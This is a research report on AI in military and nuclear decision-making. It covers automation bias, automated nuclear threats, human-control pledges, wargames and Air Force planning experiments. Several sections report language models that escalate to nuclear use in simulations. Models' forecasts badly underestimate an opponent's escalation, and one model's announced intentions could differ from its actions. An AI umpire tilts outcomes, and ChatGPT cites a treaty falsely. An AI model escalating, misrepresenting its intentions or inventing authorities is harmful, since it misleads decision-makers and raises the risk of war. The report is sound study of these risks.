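Better intelligence might lower the risk of escalation by exposing a bluff. CSIS draws on the theory of bargaining between states, which holds that restraint is harder to encourage when rivals know little about each other's strength and resolve. If a government threatens to invade but AI analysis of satellite images shows that its troops have no fuel, its rival can stand firm without mobilising. Resolve is harder to observe, and Just Security cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's main question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn by counting missiles. Exposing a bluff can backfire if the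 humiliated leader escalates to save face.

Armed forces have their own reasons for caution. Horowitz argues that they want their systems to work, test them before use and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders avoid limiting their own options because they want to keep a way out of a conflict. These are good reasons to expect few governments to hand over launch decisions, but they are less reassuring about AI warnings and advice, which leave leaders formally in control. The Patriot shootdowns also show that a military can field a seriously flawed system despite wanting it to work.

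Brookings gives a different reason to doubt that AI will make wars uncontrollably fast. Military problems are often ambiguous and reliable data is often scarce, so AI should increase the need for people to decide what data to collect, what to predict and what to do. If so, human judgment will limit how quickly forces can act, even if their software is fast. Brookings expects that conflicts involving AI could drag on with unclear results. A long conflict leaves more time for diplomacy than a sudden one, but it also gives operators many more AI outputs to misjudge.

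### Why a secure nuclear force matters

Horowitz thinks both the fears and the hopes could prove right at different times. When a technology is new, people may expect too much of it and fall into automation bias. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little even though it has improved. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance.

Nuclear warning may never reach that last stage, because operators have no real attacks to learn from. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust in an effective missile-detection system might even help by guarding against automation bias.

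His main argument concerns second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A state confident in this ability gains little from reacting at machine speed, because it can retaliate however fast the attack comes. It can keep unreliable AI out of its nuclear forces and wait for confirmation of a warning. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to accept the risks of AI to gain speed. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, a secure force lowers *D*, the harm from delay, and so makes leaders more willing to check even an output they trust.

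Some of the evidence fits this argument. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear command, and Horowitz expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. The Soviet Union feared an attack that would kill its leaders, so it built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to lower-level officers. Horowitz adds that autocratic leaders who distrust their own soldiers may like machines that let them rely on fewer people.

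In the podcast interview, Horowitz raised a serious objection to his own argument: perhaps only the United States has a reliable second-strike capability. Russia and China have worried for decades about an American attack that would destroy their leadership. If most nuclear states feel insecure, his argument gives a reason to expect most of them to use AI dangerously.

AI can enter nuclear warning even when a state has a secure retaliatory force. Horowitz considers some integration inevitable, because nuclear command relies partly on sensors that conventional forces also use, and those forces are adopting AI. Confidence in their ability to retaliate gives leaders a reason to wait, but an operator may still believe a false output. Horowitz also acknowledges that many small uses of AI, each fairly reliable, might interact in ways that are hard to predict.

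### Do automated nuclear threats work?

A government might also automate nuclear weapons to frighten an adversary. A threat to use them against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. That prospect would not deter a computer programmed to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation can make such threats more effective, though only modestly.

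Their evidence comes from three British survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) had reported in January in *Delegating Destruction*. The experiments tested a threat meant to stop NATO from defending one of its members, rather than automated retaliation for a nuclear attack, which was Perimeter's purpose.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Putin kept control of the launch in one version, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

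In the two public surveys, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one version. The second survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence explaining that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Members of Parliament saw both versions of this shorter text, in random order. The exact percentages for MPs in the table come from an earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

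| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of a launch if NATO intervenes** | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| **Willingness to intervene with missiles or aircraft** | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | No clear change | Support down about 9 points |
| **Perceived chance of a mistaken launch if NATO holds back** | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

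Automating the threat made it more credible to the public, but in the harder test it did not clearly make them less willing to intervene. MPs' willingness to intervene fell by nine points, or about ten people, although they did not find the automated threat more credible. Making the threat explicit affected its credibility among MPs more than automating it did. When Putin warned NATO not to intervene without mentioning nuclear weapons, MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at 34.3 percent.

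A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying it. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of a launch by about as much when NATO held back as when it intervened, so on average people did not think that holding back would protect them any more from the computer than from Putin. The same was true of MPs, who thought that intervening would add about 12 percentage points to the risk with Putin in control and 11 with the computer. Automation still made both groups less willing to intervene, which a simple comparison of these risks does not explain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public.

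A real government would have trouble proving to an adversary that it had automated its weapons. It would be unlikely to reveal the software, and it would have an incentive to bluff so that it could gain influence without the risk of automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim could influence the target if the target considers it reasonably possible. Their experiments did not test this, because participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

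The tactic is tempting because the crisis may end without a wider war if the target backs down. But if the machine misidentifies something else as a NATO missile, it may launch a nuclear weapon with no operator able to question the warning.

### What the United States and China agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, in remarks published by the American Presidency Project. The official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the understanding as informal and want a legally binding agreement that includes more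 nuclear powers. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not.

The statement covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons but not the intelligence on which a person bases that decision. An AI could report incoming missiles, a second AI could judge the report credible, and a third could recommend a response, leaving a president five minutes to approve it. This arrangement would be consistent with the statement because the president would still have made the decision. Launch on warning would also be consistent with it, as long as a person gave the order.

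Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable identified eight ways to use AI in nuclear systems, including early warning, war planning and advice to the president. A pledge about launch decisions places no specific limit on any of those three. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but that phrase sets no limits either. The statement also does not apply to conventional operations that could start a crisis between the two countries, such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

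Extending the pledge to intelligence would be difficult. Horowitz expects AI to spread through most military systems, and he doubts that states would let a rival inspect their nuclear software to check how they use AI. The US government made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to both "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. But a person in the loop can still believe a false output, as the analyst behind the report on the Chinese ship apparently did.

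## What do crisis simulations show about AI advice and escalation?

In crisis simulations so far, people have been reluctant to give an AI control of weapons, and language models playing national leaders have often escalated, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. None of these simulations gave players an AI's advice to escalate and recorded whether they took it, so the results don't show how people would respond to such advice.

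### What each kind of game can measure

AI advice changes the risk of escalation only if it differs from what leaders would have done anyway and they follow it. Let *h* be the chance that leaders would escalate without advice, *m* the chance that the AI recommends escalating, and *r* the share of cases in which leaders simply do what the AI recommends. The chance of escalation is then:

(1 − *r*) × *h* + *r* × *m*

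Consider a case in which leaders would escalate in 20 percent of crises on their own, and an AI recommends escalation in 60 percent. The chance of escalation rises to 24 percent if they follow the AI one time in ten, and to 52 percent if they follow it eight times in ten. If the AI recommends escalation in only 5 percent of crises, following it eight times in ten lowers the chance to 8 percent.

Simulations in which language models play the leaders provide evidence about *m*, and those that compare models with people also show the gap between *m* and *h*. To learn about *r*, and so measure trust at all directly, researchers need to study people who make decisions with an AI system at hand.

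The formula uses the same *r* whatever the AI recommends, but *r* probably varies. In the Israeli targeting experiment, people were most reluctant to follow the AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

### An AI weapon near Taiwan

A Stanford team ran a game that directly measured trust in a weapon rather than in advice. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An early version of the paper had 107 experts.

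Each team played senior US officials advising the president in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and had fired on a US helicopter. The group's commander wanted to switch on a new AI system that linked all the ships' defences, told friend from foe and chose which targets to engage first. It had passed its tests, but no crew had used it in a crisis. According to the briefing, letting it fire on its own would make the group 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

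Some teams were told that the AI system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others were told 95 to 99 percent. Some were told that the crews had only basic training on the system, and others that the crews had trained thoroughly in conditions much like the crisis. The teams could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, have people do both, or hold fire.

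Neither the accuracy figure the teams heard nor the training had a detectable effect on their recommendations. This looks like poor calibration, since a system that errs 1 to 5 percent of the time deserves more trust than one that errs 15 to 30 percent of the time. But if the teams split evenly, only 24 heard each figure, so a gap of less than about 28 percentage points in how often they chose an option could have been statistically insignificant.

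The teams may also have thought both systems too unreliable. The scenario then describes hundreds of incidents in three days. In 300 incidents, the better system would misjudge between 3 and 15, and the worse one between 45 and 90. A team that thinks one mistaken volley could start a war has good reason to restrict both systems.

CSIS also found, in randomised games in early 2023, that players with at least ten years of national security experience followed much the same strategy whatever they knew about a rival's level of AI. The games tested beliefs about the rival's systems, so they don't measure players' trust in their own side's.

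In the Stanford game's second move, the president switches on the weapon whatever the team advised, and it kills Chinese fishermen. China then either tries to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, or protests and withdraws its boats. Unlike the accuracy figures, China's response changed what the teams chose.

### Human control, with machine help

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme at Stanford, described the later games in an interview with the institution. About 300 people had played by then, over two or three years. The games seem to belong to the same series, so that figure probably includes many of the 214 experts. Her preliminary finding was that "people don't trust the AI", but the distrust she described is fairly narrow. Players wanted the machine's help, but with a person overseeing it, even if that made it less effective.

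*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) is a journalist's account of playing in a Hoover game in autumn 2025. His group played Chinese military leaders, who had a similar system that was 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group required a human order before the system could fire, and none relaxed that rule as the crisis got worse. A few days into the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway.

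The misfire is scripted, so the game can't show whether human approval would have prevented it. It also doesn't show how the person giving approval would handle each target the AI proposed. A team can insist on human control and then assign an operator who approves every target. The Hoover games are good evidence that people hesitate to delegate the authority to fire, but weak evidence about automation bias in the people who retain that authority.

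### Language models in the same seats

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models play the Taiwan game: versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024. In each game, one model wrote out a discussion among six officials and then chose their actions. This part of the study compares models with people and doesn't measure trust, since no human player saw what the models chose.

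The two moves offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of the human teams. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than people to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets for a person to fire at.

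GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three, ordering the ships to fire on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the others. Giving it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made that order 17 percentage points more likely, possibly because protecting American lives was first on the list.

The models were poor at imitating disagreement. The officials they simulated rarely argued, and describing all of these officials as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. A commander who used such a model to rehearse a debate among colleagues would get a false consensus.

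The researchers also scored each response for aggressiveness, and the models scored higher when they wrote out a discussion before choosing. But the score counts collecting foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive acts, so it allows only rough comparisons between players and is a poor guide to the risk of war.

A team at George Mason University adapted the same scenario in December 2023 and formed a very different impression of GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) compares a committee of human experts with one run by an unmodified GPT-4. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately. The humans threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly reacted to events and recommended high-level diplomacy, although late in the game it signalled that it might escalate.

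GPT-4's recommendations were also broader. It proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. The humans said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. That is a guess by people who had received no AI advice, but the game produced no better evidence about trust. GPT-4 left some questions unanswered, which a real staff would have found hard to accept.

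The team playing China attacked two of Taiwan's outlying islands when it faced GPT-4, but backed down when it faced the human committee. Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. If so, a lower *m* doesn't guarantee a safer outcome, because an adversary may take advantage of restraint. But Jaffer and Jones ran the game only once, with Americans playing China, and the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions.

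### Nuclear crises between language models

In other experiments, language models play every side. No person takes part, so these experiments measure how models behave and don't directly measure trust. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an influential experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider. Language models ran eight countries in scenarios that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. In a policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the researchers add that the behaviour was hard to predict. The models, which date from 2023, included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, as Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*.

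*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them more severe, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

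| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| **Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Reached a threat against cities or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, by accident |

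Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). However, he counts every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, and two of the higher options are threats against cities that involve no launch. In three cases he mentions, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with actual use may be as low as 17. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats, which is also correct because both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 20 of the games.

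Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to where they had started, made up about 7 percent of choices. Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline, where it typically went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities. Its most extreme action in a typical game without one was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. Payne attributes the difference to time pressure, but acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the prompt included a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a scenario about mining rights, where defeat meant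 economic decline, so the threat of annihilation can't fully explain the escalation.

### Where does the escalation come from?

Payne's scoring rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead wins the game. Threats against cities have little effect on territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so both sides have a reason to use one. A model that plays well under these rules will escalate, even if it might advise a real government differently.

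*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models escalate because of the text they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings, whose contents never reach the training data.

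In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put two AI-run nuclear powers into a simulated border crisis and let them set their own goals. League and Dawson expected escalation. The two countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

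League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game had different goals from Payne's, and it also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, so they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately.

The George Mason result is consistent with the set-up affecting a model's advice. GPT-4 looked cautious when it gave advice in its own words. In the Stanford version, the model had to predict what a team of humans would choose from a list. Keating also notes research in which better prompts produced less escalatory options. Training material and set-up could both contribute, since a model could learn coercive strategy from books and use it mainly when told to win.

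If goals turn out to be the cause, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a commander who consults an AI during a crisis normally has an objective and will put it in the prompt.

### What if an operator simply took the advice?

A staff officer might ask a model like Payne's for options and pass on whatever it produces. The commander can see an aggressive recommendation and object to it, but a missing option is harder to notice. If the model never lists a concession, a commander who treats the list as complete may never think of one. This is an error of omission, like the missed launcher that has no yellow box. The list can also help. GPT-4's list included evacuation plans that the human committee had overlooked.

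The models' forecasts could also mislead the officer. In Payne's games, between 6 and 11 percent of each model's forecasts underestimated the opponent's escalation by at least 200 points on his scale, the gap between a nuclear test and a nuclear strike on a military target. Some of the worst errors came just before GPT-5.2 attacked. It had backed down repeatedly, and the opposing models forecast that it would do so again. An officer who accepted such a forecast would leave their own forces unprepared.

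Deadlines may worsen both an AI's advice and operators' checking of it. Hurried people look at less evidence, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when its scenario had a time limit. An officer who had used it through weeks of low tension would have seen mostly restraint and might reasonably trust it, with no sign of how its advice would change as a deadline approached.

These results don't mean that a government using these models would go to war. Payne's models played leaders in a contest they could win, whereas a model that advises a leader may offer several options and their risks. Other officials would see the advice and could argue with it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the real danger is AI making people more likely to choose war.

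In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating also doubts that keeping a human in the loop is much comfort if all of that person's information comes from AI. The games with human players barely address this problem, because the organisers supplied the facts and the players had no reason to doubt them.

### How far can anyone trust a game?

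Human players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson point out that games also give people a strong bias towards action, since teams that have come to play are unlikely to choose to wait. The Hoover players' caution about AI is more convincing because they showed it despite this bias, although being cautious in a game puts no real ships at risk.

Schneider says that undergraduates play games about grand strategy much as experienced officials do. But when her team ran an earlier game in South America, officers there were more willing than NATO officers to strike early at an enemy's nuclear forces. The Stanford sample was skewed towards Americans, so its results may not hold for other governments.

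The results of games have sometimes matched later events. Schneider describes the Sigma games of 1964, in which senior American officials worked through a war in Vietnam. The games indicated that intervention would be long and expensive and that gradual escalation would fail, but the officials went ahead anyway. One famous success doesn't establish how often games are right, and there has been no nuclear war to compare with the results of nuclear games.

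Games between models are easy to repeat, but Payne ran only 21. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in one of them, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 24 percent. More games would narrow that range but would not remove any bias in the model or the rules. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, and Payne's three models differed so much from one another that there is little reason to assume their successors behave the same way.

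Models may also behave too rationally to stand in for real leaders. George Mason's National Security Institute had an AI play Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. It reports in *Playing the Adversary* (2026) that AI can produce highly rationalised behaviour that underrepresents leaders' psychology and political volatility. Officers who practise against such an opponent could come to expect real adversaries to behave the same way.

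Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, considers it vital to find out where AI might make nuclear decisions worse. A game could test this by having each team record its own first choice, then giving some teams escalatory advice from an AI, others restrained advice and others none. Finding enough players would be difficult. To detect a rise in escalation from 30 to 50 percent of teams with reasonable reliability, researchers would need roughly 90 teams in each group. Schneider's earlier series of games on cyberattacks and nuclear command took three years to assemble about 115 teams in total.

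## What have staff exercises shown about speed and quality?

AI has helped military staffs produce plans much faster, but there is little evidence that the plans are better. The US Air Force has published speed figures for most of its recent experiments, but accuracy figures for both people and machines for only one. In staff exercises, unlike in most crisis simulations, officers work with an AI tool, and observers can sometimes see whether they question it.

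### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, said in a conference speech that the original task was for software to look for possible targets in surveillance data and for staff to pass them digitally to whoever would fire (MeriTalk, 2024). *Beyond Targeting* reports that the first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By October 2021, the colonel in charge of the work was reporting that decisions that might have taken five hours took one, with better accuracy, which has become the most widely repeated figure (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*).

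Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise.

The comparison measures how many people it takes to reach a certain level of performance, not how quickly they decide or how often they are wrong, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises. The two headcounts may also cover different things, since the figure of 20 leaves out the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software. Much of the gain came from giving artillery staff direct access to satellite data and replacing a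 manual approval process, so even a matched comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of AI.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that each target takes a hundredth of the human labour it used to. If the 2003 cell spent ten working hours on a target, the new one would spend six minutes. Some of those ten hours will have gone on copying data between systems, which can be cut without harm, but some presumably went on checking. The comparison doesn't show how much of each has disappeared. Cogbill himself gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

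### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Teams of programmers, mostly from industry, built AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers worked on invented problems.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
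|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Respond to problems such as striking a target or refuelling aircraft | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | Draw up plans that combine air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare |
| **Operators** | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
| **Speed** | Seven times faster with AI | Ten plans in about 8 seconds with AI, three in about 16 minutes without | Under a minute for AI, about 19 minutes for people |
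| **Quality** | AI errors "on par" with human errors | Accuracy "on par" with people; one tool's recommendations 70% valid | 97% of plans viable for the best AI tool, 48% for people |

In DASH 1, the same staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. They dealt with twice as many problems the second time and found three times as many valid solutions. Practice probably explains some of that improvement, but hardly the reported sevenfold increase in speed. Having half the staff use the AI first would have shown how much practice contributed.

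The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) claims that the software in DASH 2 was as accurate as people. Shortly afterwards, however, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the experiment, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud. Both accounts could be true if the human crews made as many mistakes as the software.

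An error like that is easy to miss because the plan looks sensible unless someone considers the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also says subtle errors are easy to miss, and adds that correcting them takes more expertise. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left programmers no time to build in checks. The Air Force hasn't said whether the crews noticed the bad plans themselves or evaluators found them afterwards, which would reveal the most about how much the crews relied on the AI.

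#### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people in the DASH 3 exercise took about 19 minutes to draw up plans. Of these plans, 48 percent were viable, compared with 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the participants and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. People and software received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all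 the briefing data so its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The 97 percent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes the human participants in general. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores. If six tools are equally good and their scores depend partly on luck, the top score will overstate how well any of them would do next time.

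DASH 3 also can't show whether the programmers had fixed the kind of mistake that the general described after DASH 2, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added weather by hand, as events such as a closed airfield or a delay, so a tool that ignored cloud over the target might not have scored any lower.

The main limitation is that the headline figures compare AI plans with human plans. They don't measure how well people did when they had the AI's plans to work from. Henley reports that the operators began as sceptics and came to trust the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Whether her trust was well calibrated depends on which tool she was using and whether she could identify the 20 percent that needed fixing. People whose own plans were viable only about half the time may have struggled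 to do that.

#### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force connected several of these tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed what to do about a target, a second ranked the available weapons and a third worked out the support they would need. Mistakes can build up in such a chain. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

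In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said early trends showed a "significant acceleration" in decisions, though the analysis was still under way. The Air Force gave no accuracy figure. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH. The laboratory involved had collected quantitative data, but the Air Force published no figures for speed or accuracy.

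### Did the staffs question the AI?

A few smaller exercises are more informative about this than the Air Force's experiments. At the US Army War College in July 2025, officers on a staff course used Donovan, a classified system that ran GPT-4o, in a wargame about a Pacific campaign. The instructors had discouraged them from using it at the start, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as they could. The plan did not account for limits on resources.

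In a game described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), a team using AI took 30 minutes to notice a mistake in a plan. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe their evidence as anecdotal, call this automation bias and anchoring. The player's remark fits that explanation, but a team can also spend half an hour on a bad plan of its own, and there was no team without AI for comparison.

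In another exercise that month, Army strategists developed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, a rare case in which people apparently received more aggressive advice from an AI and didn't take it. However, neither the strategists nor the AI considered Taiwan, an omission that the exercise's lead facilitator noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't, by design, make that kind of leap. One omission by one model can't establish such a general limit, particularly as the scenario never mentioned Taiwan, but it does show that a staff can't count on an AI to catch what the staff has missed.

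#### An optimistic umpire

The US Army's Command and General Staff College used a language model as an umpire to decide the outcomes of battles in a planning game. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and two students there, reports that long, detailed prompts consistently tilted the results towards the friendly side, so people often had to step in. When the staff ran two copies of the AI side by side, they found the results from the one with a shorter prompt more realistic. They had no independent standard of realism, so this shows only that its results matched their judgment more often.

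On the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI ruled that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked why. The AI pointed to the battalion's air and artillery support, which the staff had unconsciously treated as having little effect. They then ran the turn again with weaker support:

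| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The test is evidence for the AI's explanation, since the result got worse when the support did, but the article goes too far in treating it as proof that the AI's logic was sound. All four numbers came from the same model, so the test doesn't show that 75 percent was the right answer. A model that overrated every kind of firepower would have produced the same pattern. The article also doesn't mention repeat runs, and a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a gap of five points might be random variation. Even so, the staff challenged a surprising output, tested the reason for it and discovered an assumption of their own, which is much better than simply accepting or rejecting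 the number.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway also tried a language model as an umpire, in a November 2025 game called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. In the first of three phases, the AI ran the whole game without people. It told a coherent story but made critical mistakes in procedure. In the second, people joined in, and the AI explained the rules well but applied them badly. It did much better after the designers rewrote the rules in a structured format, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). The centre gave neither timings nor the number of players. In the first two phases, a user who judged the AI by its story or its explanations would have trusted it too much. Players could check its rulings against a rulebook, which a staff in a real crisis won't have.

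#### A false treaty claim in the Arctic

The George Mason game mentioned earlier put 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries against ChatGPT, which played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The participants had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response, and some said that the speed of the AI's moves kept them under constant pressure. Nobody measured whether this pressure made their decisions worse.

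A game organiser checked each of the AI's moves for obvious errors before the attachés saw it. The National Security Institute reports that at least two errors got through. The AI offered Poland favourable terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It also justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention doesn't provide for such a zone.

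The attachés did well to catch this, but they had reason to be suspicious because they were reading an adversary's claims. Officers who found the same citation in a legal brief from their own side's AI would have less reason to look it up.

### Where did the saved time go?

A staff that saves 50 minutes can use them to check its work, make more decisions or act sooner. At MASH, at least one crew made more decisions. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports that Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier, and completed five or six with the tool. At about ten minutes per tasking, the crew could instead have completed one and spent the rest of the hour checking it for mistakes.

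The XVIII Airborne Corps used its gain from AI to work with a smaller staff. Its leaders next aim to reach a thousand decisions an hour, which would use up any time left over. The staff college instead used the AI's speed to run the same turn four times.

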